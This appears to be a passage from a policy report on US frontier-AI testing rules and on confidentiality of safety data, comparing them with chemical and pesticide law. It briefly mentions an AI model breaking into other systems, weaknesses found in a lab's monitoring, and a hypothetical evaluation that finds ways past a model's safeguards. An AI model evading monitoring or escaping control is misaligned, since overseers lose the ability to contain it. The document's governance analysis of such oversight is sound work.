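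The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished in September. Officials reviewed the framework with more than ten AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The officials said that for now they would not ask to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

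Federal testers can therefore learn how well a finished model hacks, if its developer cooperates. Nothing the White House has announced would give them the developer's training records, usage logs or incident records. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but that doesn't justify hiding how many models the government has tested or which companies took part.

The scheme is also less voluntary than it sounds. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model threatens national security. In mid-June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House what that decision was based on and what criteria it uses to evaluate models.

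This resembles EPA's leverage over new chemicals, where the threat of a restriction persuaded manufacturers to run tests that no rule required. But the statute told manufacturers what EPA had to find before restricting a chemical. An AI company facing a secret threshold can't tell what evidence would satisfy officials, so it has little reason to produce any before they ask.

### The Accord and its timetable

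On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed Europe's Code of Practice, did not sign the accord.

The Accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

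- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff and auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

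The Accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators might eventually codify the measures. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out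 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies face no penalty for missing a date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

A company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for having standards for the auditor to check, so the company and auditor may agree on the scope of the audit first and fit the standards to it later.

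The Accord could still produce new evidence, because an outsider who examines a company's controls may find faults that its staff have missed. But the auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers sends their findings to the government or the public. The roadmap is the only item on the December list that companies promised to announce. Sponsors in the High Production Volume Challenge, by comparison, promised to publish their data. Some audit findings may still reach officials through the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires, if an audit counts as a risk assessment.

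Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or leave its biggest risks out of the audit, and still keep its promise. Desai has an obvious interest in rules that favour accredited firms like Schellman, but the objection is valid, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and agrees what the audit will cover, and nobody outside the company has to approve any of this.

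### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill with text dated July, would turn much of this into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, covering similar kinds of incident and using the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

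The duties would depend on computing power and money, so officials would not need any sign of danger to trigger them. A developer qualifies by training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It becomes "large" if over three years it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the duties could miss equally capable models if developers learn to build them with less computation.

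Large developers would have to register each year before developing or operating a frontier model, so officials would know which companies to question. These developers would also publish a safety framework, hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow it, and normally send the government quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers would publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the law would probably have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

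The bill's main addition is a requirement that each very large developer retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, including those for models it uses only internally. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first.

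Commerce could also demand an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer had fixed a problem, or follow up on a significant change in risk. This power is the bill's closest match to EPA's test order. Officials would have to show a need for information rather than evidence of harm. The verifier, however, would choose the methods under a plan that Commerce had approved.

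The standard the verifier would apply is less promising. It accepts safeguards if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 10 percent the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by that much, because there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. Before 2016, EPA had to weigh benefits against risks in a similar way for every chemical it wanted to restrict, which gave companies a reason not to measure the harm.

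A developer that refused the verifier access could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. That is more than a fifth of daily revenue for a company just above the $5 billion threshold, and a much stronger incentive than SB 53's single fine of up to $1 million. But the model would stay in use unless the Secretary of Commerce suspended it. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk or, for a suspension of up to 45 days, make a preliminary determination of one. The burden of persuasion would therefore remain with the government.

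The bill would make this emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would also stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Instead, state attorneys general could receive some of the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

The timetable is also weak, because the duty to retain a verifier would never begin if no organisation qualified. Very large developers would have at least a year to retain one, starting when Commerce licensed the first verifier able to take on a client.

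### The Senate bills

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board, require access to a model 45 days before its release, and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. With a fixed date, officials would not have to argue over whether a model looked dangerous enough to examine. They would also have two weeks more than the June order's maximum.

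Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, the day of the Accord. A single objection defeats such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators had published no text. These terms come from a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

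The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Who runs the tests matters more here than in the FRONTIER Act, because a government that relies on a developer's own tests will rarely find grounds to block that developer's model. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by late September and that Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

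After the summer's break-ins, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They wanted a vote on their 2025 bill to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Under the bill, which Kwon and Casper used as their example, the Department of Energy could obtain a developer's code, training data and model on request. This would give the department more of the underlying evidence than a test of the finished model could.

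### Government examiners and assigned verifiers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 for lacking audits, published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. ARI believes no healthy market for independent verifiers exists yet, so it proposes that the government examine developers itself. One federal team would test models, and another would continuously inspect each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

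Private verifiers would begin work later, and only for types of risk where the regulator had certified that enough qualified firms existed. At first, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine the developer. Eventually, two verifiers would carry out most examinations, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. The government would continue to do some examinations itself, partly so that its staff could still recognise bad work.

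The assigned verifier is the best idea in the plan. An assigned firm has much less reason to go easy on a developer, because it doesn't depend on that developer for its next contract. ARI would weaken the financial tie further by passing developers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs, rotating verifiers, and capping the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap would be hard to set in such a small market. If five developers paid equal fees, a verifier that worked for all five and had no other business would still get 20 percent of its revenue from each.

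ARI also disagrees with the FRONTIER Act about liability. The House bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct. ARI would allow limited protection while the government also examines the same risks, then reduce it once officials rely mainly on the verifiers. ARI's approach makes more sense because a verifier that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to run an expensive test.

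The plan would cover developers that had trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had spent $100 million on training in the past year. Binding federal standards would specify what their safety frameworks must contain, and examiners would judge whether each framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. If the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved, so missing evidence would delay the developer as it does a drug company.

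Senior officials could also halt a model immediately in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. To keep the order in force, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

### Comparing the proposals

| | What triggers the duty | Who tests | Who pays | If evidence is missing | How a court would review a demand |
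|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company's signature | The company, then an auditor it hires | The company | No penalty | No legal demand to review |
| FRONTIER Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | A licensed verifier the developer retains | The developer | Daily fines, but the model stays in use unless officials find an imminent catastrophic risk | Probably by asking whether officials acted arbitrarily |
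| ARI's plan | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million a year on training | Federal examiners, later joined by verifiers | The government for its examiners; developers for verifiers, through a fund | Work halts while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute | No standard for ordinary examinations; substantial evidence for an emergency halt |
| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Not settled | Officials could block a model they judged unsafe | A developer could challenge a block in federal court |

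The legal standards in the last column could determine how often officials use their powers. EPA lost the quail case because TSCA requires substantial evidence for a test order and EPA had left its evidence out of the order. The FRONTIER Act sets no special standard for an extra assessment, so judges would presumably apply the more lenient standard they use for most agency decisions. Officials would still have to give their reasons when they order the assessment. ARI would reserve the stricter standard for stopping a model, which is a better use of it because a mistaken halt costs a developer far more than a mistaken test.

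### The case against mandatory testing

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Delay is the most obvious way testing could do that. Europe's Code of Practice already calls for outside evaluators to have at least 20 working days with a model, so the 45 days in the Schatz–Warner bill would add about two and a half weeks if federal testers worked at the same time. The greater danger is that an understaffed agency would fall behind schedule. If AI companies had to wait for its decision, they could face delays like those in EPA's reviews of new chemicals.

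Critics also worry that large firms will shape the rules to keep out competitors. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that early restrictions on models would leave the market to a few companies with closed models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, wants mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous releases. Each position suits the companies that hold it, so neither is very good evidence of how testing would affect competition. High thresholds protect most small firms. The FRONTIER Act protects them better than ARI's plan because the Act's verification duty begins only after a company has spent $10 billion on AI in three years.

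The tests themselves are a more serious difficulty. Benchmarks written into law today could soon stop measuring anything useful, and a model that passed them might look safer than an untested one. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete, but that wouldn't create better methods. These limits are a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to deny outsiders access, since David Rein didn't need a standard test to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

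Opponents also point to China. Trump wrote in September that President Xi had promised to do nothing to stand in the way of AI. If the American lead is short, a rule that delayed only American companies could be harmful even if the delay lasted just a few weeks. But the administration already delays releases. ARI says officials regularly block them on unspecified criteria, and a law with published criteria and a fixed timetable might delay companies less. The FRONTIER Act would also apply to foreign developers that operate in American commerce and exceed its thresholds, though officials could do little about a Chinese model that Americans had already downloaded.

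## 1976–2026: Confidentiality claims over safety data

A law that makes a company produce evidence must also specify who may see it. The law can separately allow officials to read a test result, pass it to a state agency or a doctor, or publish it. Companies usually object most to publication, because competitors can read whatever is published. That concern about competitors is a poor reason to keep a result from the regulator or from a hospital treating a patient.

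### Secrecy under the 1976 law

EPA could read whatever a chemical company filed under TSCA. But if the company marked something as confidential business information, such as a trade secret, EPA generally could not share it outside the federal government and its contractors, even with state regulators or foreign governments. Stephenson found in 2005 that about 95 percent of premanufacture notices contained at least one such claim. Some state officials wanted the toxicity information for emergency plans, to warn fire and ambulance crews about very poisonous substances at local factories.

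The 95 percent figure overstates the secrecy, since it counted a notice even if the company had hidden only a customer's name. TSCA also never protected health and safety studies themselves from disclosure. But outsiders can do little with a study of a chemical they cannot identify, and about half of the confidentiality cases that EPA has had to review since 2016 involve a chemical's identity.

Before 2016 a company's confidentiality claim generally stood unless EPA challenged it. GAO reported in 1994 that EPA had won some challenges but lacked the resources to contest a significant share of claims. A decade later EPA still did not routinely challenge claims, so Stephenson could not tell how many were warranted. As with restrictions, EPA had the burden of persuasion, and companies benefited if it did nothing.

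### Claims that need reasons and expire

In 2016, Congress shifted more of the work of justifying secrecy to companies. Under section 14 of TSCA, a company that wants to keep information secret must state that it has protected the information, that no other federal law makes it public, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that nobody could readily discover the information through reverse engineering. An authorised official must certify that these statements are true.

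For many claims, the company must also substantiate the claim by giving its reasons for wanting secrecy. These claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, which it can do any number of times. Congress exempted several kinds of information from both the substantiation requirement and the ten-year limit, including manufacturing processes, sales figures, customers' names, exact production volumes and the identity of a chemical not yet on the market.

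The reform let more people see confidential material:

- State, local and tribal governments can get it to administer or enforce a law, if they have an agreement with EPA to keep it secret.
- Doctors, nurses and government health or environmental professionals can get it by explaining in writing why they need it and signing a confidentiality agreement.
- In an emergency, medical staff and first responders can get it immediately and do any paperwork afterwards.

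EPA must also disclose confidential information if it decides that disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. If EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that related secrecy claims no longer apply, though the company can object.

EPA now has to review claims too, normally within 90 days. It must review nearly all claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of other claims that require substantiation. For the second group, it reviews every fourth submission.

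| Decisions up to | Total | Approved in full | Denied in full | Approved in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 572 | 523 | 15 | 34 |
| January 2021 | 1,581 | 882 | 602 | 97 |
| October 2024 | 10,229 | 6,333 | 2,846 | 1,050 |
| April 2025 | 10,693 | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 |

The 2019 figures, which include ten denials that were still open to appeal, come from The National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*. The rest come from successive versions of EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, including the January 2021 snapshot and the October 2024 update. EPA changed how it counted cases in August 2021, so comparisons across that date are rough.

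Companies had lost at least part of their claim in 9 percent of decisions by 2019 and in 39 percent by 2025. EPA's totals do not separate claims that failed because the information did not deserve protection from those that failed because of poor paperwork. But EPA does not pick claims for review because they look suspicious, so the result still suggests that a lot of the secrecy before 2016 would not have survived a review.

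EPA has fallen behind here as well. Based on its totals, about 7,500 cases were undecided in April 2025, nearly four times as many as it had received in the previous six months. EPA had more than 90 days to decide some of these, because Congress gave it extra years to check the names of chemicals on its existing inventory.

The first ten-year claims expired in June 2026. EPA (2026) published a list of claims due to expire by the end of July, which it updates every month. The first list had 294 claims, according to Mondaq's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*. A company must ask for an extension at least 30 days before a claim expires, or EPA may release the information without further warning. EPA said in its *TSCA CBI Claims Expiration Webinar* (2026) that it would have to review every extension request, rather than one in four. Expiry should therefore remove claims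 that companies no longer value without adding to EPA's workload, but each claim that a company still values will add to it.

Companies can also sue to keep information secret. In March 2026 the chemical maker Arkema sued EPA to stop it from handing over confidential information in Arkema's premanufacture notices. A judge in another case had ordered the disclosure. Mondaq's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that Arkema considers the order too broad and its safeguards too weak.

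### When publishing data is a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided how this applies to safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides, and had to give EPA the studies to get licences. It sued after Congress passed a law in 1978 that let EPA publish such studies and, in some circumstances, use them when considering competitors' applications.

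The Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether EPA took that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data, so the Court divided the data by date:

- Before October 1972 the pesticide law did not promise secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it.
- From then until the end of September 1978 the law did promise secrecy for data that a company marked as trade secrets. If EPA disclosed those data, it could owe Monsanto compensation.
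- From October 1978 Monsanto knew that EPA could publish its studies. It chose to submit them anyway in return for a licence, so EPA took nothing.

Even for the middle period, the Court would not stop EPA from disclosing the data. Monsanto would have to seek payment afterwards.

A legislature can therefore avoid most takings claims by announcing its disclosure rules before companies produce the data. This is easier for AI than for pesticides. A pesticide can stay on the market for decades based on old studies, but frontier developers replace their models so quickly that data from before a new law soon matters little.

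The pesticide law also shows that safety data can be made public while some information stays confidential. The U.S. Code still protects manufacturing processes and the identity of deliberately added inert ingredients, unless EPA finds that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. People who request the studies must affirm that they are not acting for a company that sells pesticides abroad, which makes it harder for a foreign competitor to use someone else's research to get a licence.

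A federal appeals court was much less willing to allow disclosure in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand, in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if its health department found that doing so could reduce health risks. The companies argued that the lists would destroy the value of their carefully guarded recipes.

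The First Circuit agreed and blocked the law. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto*, where the company had received a valuable licence in exchange for its data. Massachusetts offered tobacco companies only permission to keep selling a legal product. Torruella also thought the state had too little evidence that publishing complete lists would improve health. Massachusetts could still have collected the lists and kept them confidential.

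Advance notice may therefore not be enough if the government gives the company nothing in return. Most American AI laws have this weakness, because a developer does not need a licence to release a model. A law requiring approval before release would be more like the law in *Monsanto*. The Supreme Court gave regulators some help in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It held that the right to sell raisins was not a special government benefit, but it described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. AI developers and regulators could argue for years about whether a language model is a hazardous product in this sense.

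### Free speech and compulsory reports

American companies can also argue that a disclosure law forces them to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. A middle test, from *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech and requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, a case about lawyers' advertising, lets the government require factual, uncontroversial statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.

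Courts used to apply the lenient test to most factual disclosures by businesses. They have been less predictable since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law about notices in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has since refused to apply the lenient test to cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risks. But in 2019 it upheld a rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket.

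Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 matter more for AI. One blocked a law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech, misinformation and similar subjects. The other blocked a law that made online businesses write reports about the risks their products posed to children. The court applied strict scrutiny in both cases. It applied the First Amendment to the reports about children even though businesses would have filed them with the state in confidence. Confidential filing therefore weakens a developer's takings claim but may not defeat its free-speech claim.

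Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about products and avoid making companies give opinions on contested issues. On that advice, a law could more safely require an evaluation's score, number of participants and model version than the company's view of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These facts are also more useful to a regulator, which can draw its own conclusions from them. But an evaluation of catastrophic risk may still be too controversial to qualify for the lenient test, as the glyphosate warnings were.

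### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 is the first important test of these arguments for AI. California enacted the law in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build any generative AI system released since the start of 2022. The summary must cover twelve subjects, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

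xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made three claims: that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, that the state was forcing it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought that the law's reach back to 2022 could help the takings claim, since developers could not have known about the duty when they built the earlier models.

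Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law while the case continued. On the takings claim, he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general and abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports a similar complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI faced a dilemma, because a company that describes a secret precisely enough to prove its value may have to reveal some of it. Courts can usually solve this by reading such evidence in private.

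The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) has the longest extracts from Bernal's reasoning on speech. xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence the political views its models express. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that the law itself does not try to control what models say. Bernal considered the summaries probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

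But Bernal applied the middle test rather than the lenient one, and said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had produced more evidence. The state might have asked for more than consumers need. Bernal was less sympathetic to xAI's vagueness argument, pointing out that the law lists what a summary must contain and that xAI had itself used the word "dataset" in its complaint.

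xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the proceedings in the lower court. xAI told the appeals judges that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

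The summaries that companies have published make xAI's fears look exaggerated. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI itself have all posted one. OpenAI's describes its sources in broad groups, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. A competitor could learn almost nothing from a summary this general, though the public doesn't learn much either. If California accepts such summaries, xAI will struggle to show that the law destroys its secrets, but its takings claim becomes stronger if the state demands much more.

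The appeal matters for safety data because of the free-speech claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undermine SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling on takings or vagueness would probably do less damage to laws other than AB 2013. Opponents of the suit told Transformer that they expect California to win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief, which urges a relaxed standard for laws that give people accurate information about products. The court could rule narrowly, because it only has to decide whether to suspend the law for now.

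### What the AI laws keep secret

SB 53 lets developers redact their published frameworks and model reports to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full text for five years. It does not have to send the full text to the state, so an official who doubts a redaction would have to ask for the original, probably as part of an investigation.

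SB 53 lets companies withhold more than TSCA does. Under TSCA, a chemical company can keep manufacturing details secret but generally not the results of a health study. SB 53 has no similar exception for test results, so a developer could redact its own evaluation scores as trade secrets. It could lawfully destroy the unredacted originals after five years, whereas TSCA information becomes public if the confidentiality claim is not renewed.

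The law gives stronger protection to incident reports and risk summaries sent directly to the state, exempting them from public records requests. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't give outside researchers a way to see them.

The European Union gives its regulator much more information and the public rather less. The AI Office receives unredacted documents, and providers cannot refuse its requests on trade secret grounds. In exchange, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information, request only data they strictly need, secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. Companies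 that have signed the Code of Practice publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial and security details.

The deletion rule protects companies from having their data stolen from the regulator, but if the AI Office deletes old evaluation data, it will find it harder to notice that a developer's tests have become weaker or that a risk has grown slowly over several models.

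The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would fix the biggest gap in SB 53. It would allow redactions on similar grounds but require developers to send the Commerce Department the unredacted originals. Staff could see confidential incident and risk reports only if they had a specific need. The bill is inconsistent about the annual audit. One provision gives Commerce only a redacted version of the auditor's report, while the general rule on redactions entitles it to the original. Congress should require the original, because an audit is of little use if the company can censor it before officials read it.

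| | What the regulator sees | Who else can see it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA before 2016 | Everything filed | Federal officials and contractors | Health studies, sometimes without the chemical's name |
| TSCA since 2016 | Everything filed | Also states, doctors and emergency crews, on conditions | The same, plus many other claims once they expire |
| SB 53 | Incident reports and risk summaries, but not redacted text | Other officials, for incident reports | Redacted frameworks and model reports |
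| AI Act | Unredacted documents, and anything it needs on request | Other authorities bound to secrecy | Summaries from signatories, where necessary |
| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted copies, with a contradiction over audits | Verifiers, and state attorneys general who opt in | Redacted documents with reasons |

### Commercial secrets and dangerous ones

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put trade secrets and public safety in the same list of reasons to redact, but the two need different treatment. Publishing a trade secret harms the company that owns it, and the harm fades as competitors catch up. If a method for getting past a model's safeguards is published, it could harm anyone, and it may still work on the next model or on a rival's.

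The company is the best judge of what a competitor would find useful, so it makes sense for it to claim commercial secrecy and give reasons. But it may underestimate how much a result would help someone build a weapon, or describe a merely embarrassing result as dangerous. Government specialists should be able to overrule it in both directions, including by keeping secret something it wants to publish. Officials can also cite security to hide embarrassing things, so they should give written reasons to a court or legislative committee that can read the material.

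### Designs for restricted access

Confidential filing with a public summary is the cheapest arrangement. It may also seem to remove a company's reason not to test, since customers will not see a bad result. The earlier worked example, with a test that cost 2, a one-in-five chance of a hazard, and earnings of 100 untested, 105 proven safe or 10 known to be hazardous, shows why this mostly fails. Suppose the company must file its results in secret but may advertise good ones, and that the regulator restricts a share *p* of the hazardous products, which then earn 10. Testing is worth:

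0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × (100 − 90*p*) − 2 = 102 − 18*p*

That is more than 100 only if *p* is below one in nine. So secrecy would make the company willing to test only if it expected the regulator to ignore almost every hazard. A regulator that intends to act on the results still has to require the test.

Confidential filing also lets the company write the summary. The regulator can check the summary and correct it only if it has the full document, which California usually doesn't.

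Requiring reasons for each redaction works if somebody reads them. EPA's denials suggest that companies claim more than they can justify even when they know EPA may check. EPA receives thousands of claims, so it reviews only a sample of many of them. A regulator of perhaps 15 frontier developers could review every redaction. It could also require more than a statement of belief. Under the federal right-to-know law for hazardous chemicals (U.S. Code, 2023), a company may claim a trade secret only if it "shows each" of several facts, such as that it has not told anyone outside a short list, so the burden of persuasion is on the company from the start.

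Confidentiality claims made for commercial reasons should have expiry dates. Ten years would be far too long for AI, where a training method may be standard practice within two years. One year after release would be a reasonable starting point, with extensions for companies that can show disclosure would still harm them. Claims that cover dangerous information should not expire automatically. Officials should review them on a schedule and publish only what has become safe to release.

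Outside researchers could find errors that an overworked regulator misses. TSCA's rules for doctors offer a model for giving them access, because the person asking explains a specific need and promises secrecy, and the company does not choose who sees the data. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets researchers approved by a national regulator study internal data from the largest online platforms. The main difficulty is that researchers gain little from work they cannot publish, so an access agreement should let them publish their conclusions after a short security check.

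Restrictions on outsiders can also be too strict. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer stop its annual auditor from taking notes or removing documents, and require the auditor to read documents only on the company's premises. Some of this is sensible for model weights, but an auditor with no notes will struggle to defend a critical finding. By contrast, companies would have to narrowly tailor any restrictions on the bill's licensed verifiers, who would have to describe any serious limit on their access in their reports.

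A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, can protect both the model and the test. The developer loads an encrypted model, the evaluator loads encrypted questions, and the processor runs the test and releases only results that both have approved in advance. The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer cannot train its next model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. This could work well for repeated tests with fixed questions. It is much less suitable for an investigation like David Rein's at Anthropic, which required following up whatever looked odd. Both sides also have to trust the maker of the processor.

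### Who should see a biological-weapons evaluation

In this hypothetical example, which uses invented figures, a developer wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It recruits 100 volunteers with no training in biology and gives them a harmless laboratory-planning task that requires similar skills. Of the 50 who use only the internet, 6 succeed, compared with 15 of the 50 who also use the model with its safeguards off. Experts then spend a week trying to get dangerous answers from the version with safeguards, and find four ways to do it.

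| Material | Public | Regulator | Government weapons specialists | Approved researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates, group sizes, model version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task questions and marking scheme | No | Yes | Yes | On secure premises |
| Transcripts with dangerous answers | No | A specialist's summary | Yes | Only for a specific, approved need |
| The four ways past the safeguards | The number, and whether the company has fixed them | A description | Yes | After the company has fixed them |
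| How the company trained the model to refuse | Once its commercial claim expires | Yes | If they need it | Under a confidentiality agreement |

The success rates should be public even if the company calls them a trade secret, just as a chemical company generally cannot hide the result of a toxicity study. Publishing the group sizes is just as important. A rise from 12 to 30 percent is unlikely to be due to chance with 50 people in each group, but chance could easily produce a similar rise with 10 in each. A company that ran the smaller study could truthfully announce that it had found "no significant effect", and a reader who saw only that conclusion could not tell whether the model was safe or the study was too small to detect a risk.

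Publishing a bad result shows criminals which model to look for. The developer should therefore tell the government at once and could briefly delay publication while it repairs the safeguards, but it should not release the model first. A fixed limit, such as 30 days unless security officials extend it in writing, would keep the delay from becoming permanent.

The transcripts need the tightest control because they may contain the help the test was meant to detect. The regulator's lawyers and economists don't need them. A small group of cleared specialists should read them on secure premises and tell the regulator whether the answers were correct and how much they would have helped. Other developers may urgently need to know the four ways past the safeguards, since they could also work on their models, so government specialists should be able to share them without waiting for the first company's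 permission.

If someone later used the model to make a real pathogen, doctors and public health officials would need the relevant transcripts within hours. In a chemical emergency, TSCA gives medical staff the information first and lets the company ask for a signed agreement later. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act gives a doctor the same right.

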